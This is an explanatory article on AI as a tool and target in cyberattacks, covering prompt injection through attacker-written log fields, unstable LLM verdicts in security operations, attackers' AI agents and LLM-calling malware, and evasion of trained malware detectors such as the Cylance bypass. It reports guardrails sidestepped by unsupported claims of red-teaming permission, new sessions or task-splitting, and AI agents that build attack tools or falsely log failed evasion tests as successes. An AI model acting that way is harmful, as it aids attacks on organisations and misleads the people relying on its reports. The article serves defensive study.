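# AI as a tool and a target in cyberattacks, and the reliability of AI defences whose answers vary

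## AI security systems and the places where attackers can reach them

An AI security system is any defence in which a trained model classifies, summarises or acts on security data. In 1999 researchers began applying machine learning to intrusion detection, the task of spotting hostile activity on a computer or network. Spam filters were another early use. Trained models now score files for malware, sort alerts, summarise incidents and, in some organisations, take the first steps to contain an intruder. Many of these defences serve a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to alerts.

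Attackers also use AI, and they have learned to manipulate the AI that defenders rely on. Many of the newer defences can give different answers to the same input, so neither attackers nor defenders can tell from a single trial how a system will behave the next time.

### AI as a tool and AI as a target

"AI attack" can mean an attack that uses AI, such as having a model write a deceptive email to an accounts clerk, or an attack on an AI, such as altering a malicious program until a malware detector classes it as safe. Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, call the use of AI as a weapon "offensive AI" and the study of AI under attack "adversarial AI", and they found that academic papers and press reports tend to confuse the two. A company worried about AI-written phishing needs better email checks and payment procedures, but protecting a malware detector requires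 testing it against disguised files.

AI is both tool and target when someone uses one AI system to attack another. For example, MalGAN, a research system described by Schröer and colleagues, trains a neural network to generate malware samples that a detector will misclassify as harmless. An AI tool can also search for flaws in the ordinary software around a model. Other attacks involve AI on only one side. A spammer who misspells words to get past a filter attacks an AI without using one, as does an intruder who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library. The terms "tool" and "target" don't imply that a criminal is involved, since defenders also generate evasive malware to train better detectors.

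The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes similar distinctions in its Cyber AI Profile, a set of draft guidelines from December 2025. The profile has three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. An AI security system belongs to all three, because it defends with AI, needs protection itself, and may face attackers who also use AI.

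### Three kinds of AI security system

A trained detector takes in a file, an email or a record of network traffic and returns a score or a class. Engineers train it on past examples and choose a threshold above which it raises an alert or blocks the item. These detectors often run inside endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records behaviour on computers and blocks or reports what looks hostile. Such a detector cannot follow written instructions, so attackers rely on evasion, changing a hostile item so that the detector misses it, and on poisoning, corrupting the data that a model learns from or retrieves.

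The next kind of system uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text. The defender gives it log lines, an alert or the code of a suspicious program and asks for a verdict (such as malicious or benign), a summary or a recommendation. Defenders use LLMs mainly to handle the volume of alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents an LLM system for sorting alerts, reports that a security operations centre often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a small fraction point to genuine threats. An LLM can also explain its verdict in words, so an analyst can check the reasons and overrule the verdict.

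An agent is an LLM that can use tools over many steps. In *CORTEX*, one agent picks a line of investigation, others query logs and outside intelligence about known threats, and another weighs the evidence and reaches a decision. Agents like these only look things up, but others can act, for example by cutting a computer off from the network or disabling an account, so mistakes or attacks can do more damage. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. NIST (2026) also made agents the focus of the November draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

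A SOC may well run all three in a chain, with a detector raising the alert, an LLM reading it and an agent carrying out the response.

### One hostile web request, from log to response

When an attacker probes a company's website with a request that hides a database command, the web server replies and adds a line to its log. The server supplies the time and the status code of its reply, but the attacker supplies much of the rest: the address of the page requested, the "user agent" (a label with which a browser normally identifies itself), any data submitted with the request and, if the request tries to log in, the username. Attackers also choose some of the domain names in a company's records of network lookups. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, treat all of these as fields through which an outsider with no password and no access to the internal network can get text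 to a defender's model.

The log line goes to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store that also runs detection rules. One common rule creates an alert when the server answers with an error code in the 400s, which marks a faulty or refused request. A program then copies the alert, including the attacker's words, into a prompt for the LLM, which may search the SIEM for related events before it answers.

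| Stage | Words the attacker wrote | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Server log | Page address, user agent, submitted data, attempted username | None yet, since the log only records |
| Detection rule or trained detector | The same fields, as material to match or score | No alert, so the later stages never see the request |
| LLM's search for evidence | The same fields inside the alert, plus log lines from the attacker's other requests | The LLM looks in the wrong place and finds nothing |
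| Verdict | Everything above, as input | A dismissed attack may get no further review; a harmless alert sent on costs an analyst's time |
| Summary | Any of the fields that the LLM quotes or paraphrases | An analyst reads an account that omits or plays down the attack |
| Response | Any of the fields that reach the agent in its instructions | The intruder stays, or the agent blocks a legitimate user |

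Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested the verdict stage. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. Agents built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, then had to dismiss each alert or escalate it to a human. Two rules for web-server errors like the one above produced 220 of the attack alerts.

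A false negative is a hostile item that the system judges harmless. The false-negative rate divides the missed attacks by all the attacks, missed and caught. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, and the best of them missed 91 attack alerts and caught 134:

91 ÷ (91 + 134) = 40.4%

The worst system missed 70.2% of the attacks. Overall accuracy would hide such a failure because 1,022 of the alerts were harmless. A system that dismissed every alert would be right 82% of the time and catch no attacks.

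Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. An agent using ReAct, a method in which each search result guides the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it retrieved no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents often treated it as a reason to close the case.

These rates depend heavily on how designers divide the work among agents. Tsegai and colleagues built a version in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, and which requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five other designs. All of these results come from a single scenario that consisted almost entirely of early scanning. Only two of the alerts recorded an intruder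 gaining higher privileges, too few to show how the agents would handle the later and more damaging part of an intrusion.

### Prompt injection, guardrails and attack success

The agents made those mistakes on ordinary attack traffic. An attacker who expects an LLM to read the logs can also add text meant to influence it. Planted text is text that an attacker leaves in a log, file or web page for an AI security system to read. Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction.

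The weakness lies in how developers build prompts. A developer writes instructions, adds the log lines below them, and sends everything to the LLM as one piece of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition of the NIST taxonomy, defines prompt injection in terms of this joining of untrusted input to a trusted party's prompt. David C explains that the LLM has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

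SQL injection, an older problem with databases, looks similar. Text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command, which is what the attacker in the example was attempting. Programmers can fix this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never executes the text. David C argues that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or they can mark which part of a prompt is data. These measures make injection harder, but they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model does not make internally.

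An attacker can inject text directly, by typing to the model, or indirectly, by leaving it where the system will find it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's LLM will score. Logs make indirect injection easier because a web server records every request automatically, whereas the applicant has to get a document into the recruiter's system. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the same request can contain both the intrusion and the text meant to excuse it.

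A guardrail is training or a filter that makes a model decline certain requests, such as a request to write malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a guardrail. Schröer and colleagues distinguish a jailbreak, which makes the model break a safety rule, from prompt injection, which causes unintended behaviour that may break no rule. For example, an LLM that sorts alerts in a SOC must be free to answer "benign", which is usually the right answer, so a guardrail against harmful output is not designed to stop a false "benign".

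Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which the attack works within a stated number of attempts. An attack that succeeds in 68% of single attempts is much stronger than one that succeeds on 68% of targets after twenty attempts each. The rate also depends on what counts as success. For verdicts, Pandey and Bhujang counted hostile log entries that the model labelled benign. For recommendations, they counted advice to do nothing or not to escalate. Because a summary can mislead without containing the word "benign", they also counted summaries that left the attack out.

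### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People call an AI security system unpredictable for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different test.

A model is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input under the same visible settings. *MARS* (2026), a study of LLMs that judge suspected malware, compared verdicts across ten repeated runs. Exact agreement ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the model, the type of program and the procedure for reaching a verdict. In 17 of 18 combinations, verdicts were less stable for malicious samples than for benign ones, which is worse for a defender than the reverse. Some of the variation would make no difference in a SOC, because in most configurations the runs agreed more often on whether to raise an alert than on which of four classes to assign.

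A model is sensitive if a small change in the input changes its answer. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can be sensitive. Attackers can exploit sensitivity more directly than other kinds of variation because they write part of the input.

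*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) measured how often an LLM's answers changed between identical runs and after the prompt was reworded, using the same 200 security classifications of add-on packages for AI agents. Even with the temperature, which controls how much chance enters an LLM's choice of each word, set to 0, 11 classifications (5.5%) changed between identical runs because of the hardware and serving software. Rewording the prompt changed 18 (9.0%). The paper attributes both figures to non-determinism, but a reworded prompt is a different input. The 9.0% is not a clean measure of sensitivity to wording either, because testing a new wording requires a new run, and some of those answers might have changed anyway. Testers therefore need to know how much a system's answers vary on identical input before they attribute changes to wording.

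Many defenders rent their LLM from a provider and reach it through an endpoint, a fixed network address that receives their software's requests. Providers can change the model, its safety policies or the machines that run it while the endpoint stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls the unintended changes that result "behavioural drift". *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of real changes against which to check these results. They asked two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, about the changes, and both declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The method tracks the probabilities a model gives to a single token, so a change it flags might not affect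 the model's verdicts. A SOC would have to rerun its own test cases to find out whether the verdicts had changed.

Removing all three kinds of variation would not ensure that the verdicts are right. Pandey and Bhujang ran their log-reading model at temperature 0, and with the most effective kind of planted text and no special defences, it still labelled 82 of 120 hostile log entries benign. If a system is perfectly repeatable, an attacker who finds one input that gets past it, such as a disguised malware file, can reuse that input until the defender changes something.

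## How attackers use AI

To get malware past a detector, an attacker has to make many versions and test each one. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found someone using about a dozen AI agents to do this. Investigators have also documented attackers using AI for the other steps of an intrusion, from finding a way in to sorting through what they steal. In most of these cases a person still chose the target and stepped in when the AI got stuck.

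### Finding a way in, deceiving people and writing malware

An attacker usually starts by finding out which of the target's computers face the internet, what software they run and whether that software has a known flaw. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, presented at a conference in November. The attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. The attacker could keep the instructions short because the agent ran inside a harness, software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and determines when a person needs to step in. With a good harness, even an older model that anyone can download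 becomes useful for hacking. Loui added that if a model refuses a request, the attacker can start a new session and ask again.

Attackers also use AI to deceive people. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs, the records that AI coding tools leave on users' computers. One set belonged to a fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, who was building a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency and told it never to reveal that it was an AI. The fraudster also saved a claim of authorisation in the memory that the coding tool keeps between sessions, so there was no need to argue past its guardrails each time. Talos gives no count of victims.

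Other criminals advertise AI voice bots for scam phone calls, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026). The same report cites Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which attributes 11% of initial infections to voice phishing and 6% to email phishing. These figures don't separate AI callers from human ones, so they don't show how much AI has contributed to voice phishing's larger share.

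*Fake AI, real malware*, by Sophos, describes an intrusion at a financial services organisation in which the attacker used AI to write malware. The attacker got in through a custom web application on a device that Sophos did not monitor. Investigators later found a remote-access tool, a program for controlling someone else's computer remotely, that received commands through a channel on the messaging service Slack. They traced it to a public code repository with two contributors. One account probably belonged to the attacker, and the other was Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, working as a coding agent. Over several days, the contributors added and removed features and changed the tool's internal name from "rat-agent" to the blander "svc". When the attacker moved on to computers that Sophos did monitor, Sophos' software flagged the tool by its behaviour. Claude had saved the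 attacker programming work, but the tool still had to perform actions that behavioural detection looks for.

### A laboratory for testing malware

Sophos discovered the testing operation because an unfamiliar computer appeared among those registered to a customer, and files in a test folder were setting off malware alerts. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes how the attacker used Cursor, a commercial programming tool with built-in AI, to direct agents with different jobs. One, running Claude Opus 4.5, handled core operations and set rules for the rest. Others tested malware, prepared virtual machines (simulated computers) and wrote documentation.

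Agents picked techniques from published security research, and a program built a test file by using one of them to wrap a malicious payload. The attacker's system ran the file on a virtual machine protected by an EDR product. Agents recorded the results and saved each version of the code in a version-control system. The attacker and the agents then used the recorded failures to revise the code and repeated the process. People have long developed malware this way, but Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of work to days.

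Sophos names three EDR products as targets: its own, CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's Windows Defender. But its description of the laboratory lists one machine for Sophos, one for CrowdStrike and a control machine with no EDR agent, so it is unclear how the attacker tested against Defender. If a file fails on the control machine too, the file itself is faulty and the EDR product may not have blocked anything.

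The operation produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 evasion techniques. The agents recorded many failures at first, then almost universal success after several revisions, but the laboratory's own test output did not support that claim. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, said in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, probably played a part. If an agent records a blocked file as a success, the next revision builds on a technique that doesn't work. The number of modules that could evade a current EDR product is therefore unknown, but at least some could not, since Sophos's alerts exposed the laboratory.

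Sophos linked the attacker to later ransomware attacks and data theft. The attacker had described the project as red teaming (an authorised attack that tests an organisation's defences), probably to get past Claude's guardrails. Sophos found no AI inside the malware the attacker deployed.

### Moving through the network and sorting stolen data

Once inside, an intruder looks for passwords, other computers and accounts with more privileges. Some of this work can be automated without an LLM. For example, the operator of the testing laboratory also had a program that explored a company's directory of users and computers by choosing each step from a fixed list.

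Hephaestus, a toolkit that Cisco Talos recovered, relies much more on AI. It divides an intrusion among more than a dozen agents and 15 written playbooks, each for one stage. The agents can research a victim, break in and establish lasting access without human help. No agent receives the whole plan, so a guardrail that checks one request at a time has only a harmless-looking piece of it to judge. Talos found that the operators had compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and found almost no sign that the models had refused requests.

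In November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, an open-source framework that lets an LLM run attack tools. In some intrusions, attackers using Artex gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

AI can speed up one step of an attack without speeding up the next. In a case reported by the security company Trend Micro, an attacker asked an AI to move the server that controlled a set of infected computers. The new server was running six minutes later, but when the attacker returned from a break an hour and a half after that, none of the infected computers had connected to it. The AI eventually found that an internet service was splitting the traffic between the old server and the new one. The attacker shut down the old server and the computers reconnected,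 more than two and a half hours after the move had seemed complete.

After stealing files, attackers have to work out what is in them. In an attack that Sophos investigated, the ransomware group DragonForce produced a detailed report on the stolen files while negotiating a payment. The report covered the personal information in the files and the legal risks to the victim. Sophos strongly suspects that an AI wrote it but can't prove this. An LLM could save a ransomware group time by picking out the most damaging documents while the victim is still deciding whether to pay.

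### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In the cases above, the attackers used AI, but the malware that investigators recovered was ordinary software. The Slack-controlled tool runs the same code every time, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Some newer malware instead sends a prompt to an LLM while running on the victim's computer, then acts on the answer.

Google's Mandiant has described two malware families that query AI models as they run, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. The experimental PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini model to help modify its own code. The Russian state hacking group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's national computer emergency response team calls LameHug, in operations against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL uses a Qwen model hosted online to write Windows commands for exploring each computer it infects.

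Such malware is non-deterministic because the model it calls is. A conventional program that lists a computer's files issues the same command on every identical machine, but an LLM may write a different command the next time, make a mistake in it or refuse to write one. The attacker can't fully test the malware in advance, because the model may write different commands on the victim's computer. The malware is also harder for defenders to analyse, because they can't find the commands by inspecting the file. For LameHug, Sophos considers traffic to the model's provider one of the few reliable signs of infection.

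*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Malware like this normally gets its commands from a server that the attacker runs, but CLOSEDQUORUM queries up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to choose its next action from a short menu. It takes the action with the most votes, so the choice depends less on chance. DeepSeek's vote decides a tie, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026).

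When a model chooses from a menu, small differences in how it phrases its reasoning no longer matter, but its choice can still change. Suppose DeepSeek and Qwen vote to steal data, while Mistral and Gemini vote to make the malware survive a restart. DeepSeek's vote breaks the tie, so the malware steals data. If Qwen switches its vote on the next run, the malware tries to survive a restart instead, by three votes to one. The menu also includes moving to other computers, but the sample that Talos examined has no code for this, so a vote for it achieves nothing. If all four models fail, the program sleeps and tries again. Fetterman counts refusals, malformed answers and providers' limits on requests among the program's weaknesses.

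Talos worked this out by reading the code. The public version contains placeholder account keys, so the researchers never saw the program run from start to finish. They have not confirmed that anyone has used it against a victim.

*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) analyses VOLTA, malware that calls a model only after it has stolen the victim's data. It collects passwords, payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets, adds details such as the victim's employer and home address, and asks the model to rank the victim's assets by how much money they could bring. VOLTA's developer set the temperature to 0.2, which Talos describes as giving deterministic output. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but even a setting of 0 doesn't guarantee identical ones.

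VOLTA also checks each answer for phrases typical of a refusal. If it finds one, it passes the request from a Claude model to Kimi K2, and then to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rankings for two similar victims may therefore come from different models. This does the attacker little harm, because VOLTA has already taken the data and a poor ranking only makes the data harder to use, whereas a poor choice by CLOSEDQUORUM's models could spoil the theft.

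Talos found both programs with CAIRN, a toolkit for tracking malware that uses or targets AI. A program that calls a model needs a prompt, the provider's address and often an account key, all of which can leave readable traces in the file. CAIRN searches for these traces in metadata, the file descriptions stored in malware collections, without downloading or running the files (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). One of its filters looks for text addressed to AI analysts. The toolkit then applies rules to check whether AI traces are present, whether they appear alongside signs of hostile use, and whether they match a known malware family.

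This makes large collections quick to search, but metadata can't show that a program works or that a criminal has used it. The search may miss attackers who disguise their prompts and addresses. CAIRN also covers malware that steals credentials for AI services, so a count of its finds would include programs that never call a model.

### Prompt logs, the Anthropic campaign and official warnings

The prompt logs are the most detailed evidence that AI can greatly extend what an attacker does. Cisco Talos rates one operator as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, yet that person used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a flaw in common website software, into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The system's target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files included data from 54 targets. In another case, an AI assistant performed more than 4,200 actions over two sessions for an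 operator who mostly supplied goals and occasional hints. Guardrails rarely blocked requests, since an unsupported claim of permission was often enough to get past them.

The logs also contain many failures. During the recorded period, one AI-built mass-email system never passed DKIM, a check that a message comes from the domain it names, and Gmail began limiting its messages. Another operator's AI tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Unskilled users got tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them, while experts built effective platforms for breaking into systems.

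Talos could study only people who left logs where its researchers could find them, and careful attackers may be less likely to do so. Some of the users may also have been legitimate security testers. The logs can show what an attacker achieved with AI, but there is no record of the same person working without it. They also don't show how many attackers work this way.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably Chinese and state-sponsored, that used its coding tool Claude Code. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI agents carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations against about 30 organisations around the world. In *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the security company Irregular says the case confirms that a general-purpose model with ordinary tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team.

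That percentage describes how people and agents divided the work, not how often the attacks succeeded. Likewise, about 30 is the number of organisations the campaign targeted, not the number it breached. People may have mattered more than their 10 to 20% share of the work, since an agent may issue hundreds of small commands for every decision a person makes. Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers used its service. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record of that use with a provider.

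Government agencies see incidents that no single provider can. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with effects from outages to compromised systems. Johnson reports that the officials attribute the rise to attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they considered Artex the main framework at the time. The officials said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

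US agencies gave similar accounts. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says it has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The FBI warned in December of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

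These statements are good evidence that attackers now use such frameworks against real organisations in several sectors and countries, but weaker evidence about scale. The NCSC gives no figure for either period in its claim of a "marked rise", and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the December notice names no victims, gives no number of incidents and describes people as still choosing the targets. Automated attacks are also noisy on a network, so victims may notice and report them more often than quieter intrusions.

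The same ThreatRoundup article reports 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the tool from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, on 8 October. The removal didn't stop Artex from spreading, though some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. In a Dutch government laboratory test, Artex took over an outdated code-hosting server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The test used known weaknesses, so it doesn't indicate how Artex would do against an up-to-date server.

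### Why counts of AI malware are low

Security companies that searched their own records found much less. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, reports on 405 malware samples linked to AI that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, collected. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint software:

12 ÷ 405 = 3.0%

About 97% of the samples existed only in sandboxes (isolated test systems) and on VirusTotal, a public service where people submit suspicious files. Most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. Palo Alto Networks says its products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer.

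The study shows that public collections are a poor guide to what criminals use. Its 405 samples are files with some link to AI, not a sample of intrusions, so it does not show that AI plays a part in only 3% of attacks. An AI agent on the attacker's own computer can break into a network with ordinary commands and leave no AI-linked file there. AI-written malware may also show no sign that AI wrote it. And if attackers build new malware for each victim, as analysts told Johnson they increasingly do, a file from a public collection may never appear anywhere else.

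Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases that its staff had tagged as involving AI over the 12 months to 29 June 2026. Of these, 34 were genuine hostile activity, 25 were harmless AI programming tools that had triggered alerts, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Nearly all of the 34 involved fake versions of AI products, such as a false download page for Claude that installed malware. The criminals in those cases were exploiting the popularity of AI, and Sophos does not count them as attackers using it.

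Sophos then added four cases that its analysts had found by other means, bringing the total to 38, and classed 35 of the 38 as abuse of AI products or brands. The other three were the testing laboratory, the Slack-controlled tool and a ransomware attack whose scripts looked AI-written. All three were among the four added cases, so the tagged cases included no confirmed example of an attacker using AI as a tool.

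The 34 cases therefore show how unreliable an "AI" label can be, but they are a poor measure of how often attackers use AI. Sophos acknowledges that AI assistance is often invisible in its data. It could prove what happened in the testing laboratory because the attacker had left the whole framework on a computer that investigators could examine. Sophos had not confirmed any case in its own data of malware that calls a model or of an agent running an intrusion with little human help, though it expected attackers to catch up with what the models can do.

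The dates also explain part of the gap. Sophos's review ended in June and Unit 42 published in August, while Artex appeared that summer and the NCSC dates the rise from September. But even in early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply without much change in the total if attackers were using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway. Agencies would have to publish counts of all intrusions, with and without AI, from before and after September to show whether this is happening.

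## Fooling trained detectors by changing files or training data

Trained detectors recognise malware by the properties it tends to share with earlier malware. An attacker can change some of those properties without changing what the malware does, or corrupt the examples the detector learns from.

### From file to verdict

A detector first turns a file into a list of numbers called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 3.2 million files and a method for describing each Windows program with 2,568 features, without running it. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, which outside functions the program uses, details of its digital signature and whether any of 76 text patterns appear. A traffic detector works similarly, using features such as how long a connection lasts and the number of bytes sent in each direction.

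A model then combines the features into a score, which the detector compares with its threshold. Joyce and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware. A 1% rate is too high for many uses, since it means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless files. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more malware.

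The model did much worse on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. Joyce and colleagues mixed these with 303,000 harmless files and measured how well the model's scores separated the two groups. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The model found malware from 75 families absent from its training data easier to detect, reaching 0.90 with the same harmless files.

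### Adding harmless features

The simplest kind of detector gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those it finds. Suppose that one such detector flags any file that scores 5 or more:

| Feature | Weight | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads saved browser passwords | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Starts automatically with Windows | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains compressed code | +1 | Yes | Yes |
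| Lists a common graphics library | −2 | No | Yes |
| Contains help text from a well-known program | −2 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **8** | **4** |

The attacker has added a library that the malware never uses and help text that it never displays. The altered file still steals passwords, but the detector now passes it. Either addition alone would have left the score at 6. An attacker who saw only the verdict could not have told that the first change helped.

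The negative weights reduce false alarms, because the features they apply to were more common in harmless programs in the training data. But anyone can add those features to malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) develops a defence based on monotonicity, the property that adding a feature can never lower the score. In the example, a monotone detector would have no negative weights, so the score would stay at 8. However, such a detector can't lower the score for features that suggest a program is harmless, which may lead to more false alarms, and an attacker can still try to disguise the hostile features.

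Most detectors are more complicated than this one, but the attacker's problem has the same form. Let x be the hostile file, T the set of changes the attacker can make, φ the step that extracts features, s the score and θ the threshold. The attacker looks for a change t in T such that:

s(φ(t(x))) < θ, and t(x) still does what x does.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) takes two further conditions from earlier research. The altered file should look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the change should survive any processing the defender applies before extracting features.

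### Why altered malware often breaks

An attacker who knows an image classifier's internals can calculate how to change each pixel slightly and apply those changes directly, because the result is still an image. Malware is harder to alter because it must still work afterwards. To add a feature such as a particular function call, the attacker has to insert real code, and removing a feature may mean deleting the code that steals data. The attacker also can't simply choose the ideal features and then write a program that has them, because some combinations can't occur in a working program. Network traffic has similar limits, since sending more packets usually also means sending more bytes.

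Attackers can make larger changes to malware than to images, because few people look at the bytes of a program, while changes to an image usually have to be too small for a person to notice. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, found that one evasion tool increased file sizes by more than 1,000% on average in one of their two collections. Defences that guarantee a correct verdict only for small changes therefore offer little protection against malware.

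*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many published attacks on Android detectors produce apps that don't work. A common method, transplantation, copies code from a harmless app along with everything it depends on. One attack that needed to add a single web address also brought in a whole class of telephone functions. Another attack put the address in a register that can't hold text, so the app failed to build.

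Earlier researchers often checked only that an altered app could be installed and opened, which doesn't show whether its malicious functions still work. Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered apps and compared the apps' logs and calls to Android's built-in functions. Their attack, which makes smaller changes and passes this stricter test, still roughly halved detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

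### The Cylance bypass

How an attacker searches for a change depends on what the attacker knows. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning defines an attack as white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit items and see the results. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Someone who studies a model closely can also learn things that help others who have never seen inside it.

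In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber published an analysis of CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a trained model. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they found that the model was strongly biased towards one video game. They took strings (runs of readable text) from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files. By their own account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

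SC Media traces the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had exempted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass".

The same strings worked on hundreds of files because of what the model had learned. Such detectors usually return the same score each time they see the same file. An attacker can therefore learn from one test whether a file gets through, and the result holds until the vendor changes the model. Repeatable scores also let the vendor's engineers confirm a fix by rerunning the files that got through. Cylance patched the flaw on 21 July, three days after Skylight published it, according to Spring's note for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws. NIST lists the case as a demonstration by researchers that did not lead to real attacks.

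### Evasion with only verdicts to go on

An attacker who can't inspect a detector can train a substitute, practise on it and then try the real one. McFadden and colleagues automated this attack and tested it on seven Android malware detectors, using three sets of features. Their program learned by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to an app and when to submit it to the target. The target returned only "malicious" or "benign", and the program could make up to 20 submissions for each app.

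The program got 78.8% of the malware past the targets, with an average of 7.4 submissions. When the substitute and the target had the same design and features but different training data, it got 96.6% through, with an average of 3.6 submissions. Only 43.3% of the files that had already fooled the substitute got past the target when sent without further changes. The program's learned method of altering files therefore carried over to new detectors better than the altered files did.

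A version that chose its changes and the timing of its submissions at random still succeeded on 59.4% of the malware, so skill explains only part of the success. Much of it came from being able to add harmless code and keep checking. McFadden and colleagues also calculated how each change would affect the features, without rebuilding and running every altered app. Their changes rely on transplanted code, which Scano and colleagues found often fails to build, so the success rate for working malware may be lower. The attacker in the Sophos testing laboratory used a similar cycle of changes and checks, but tested the files against real EDR products.

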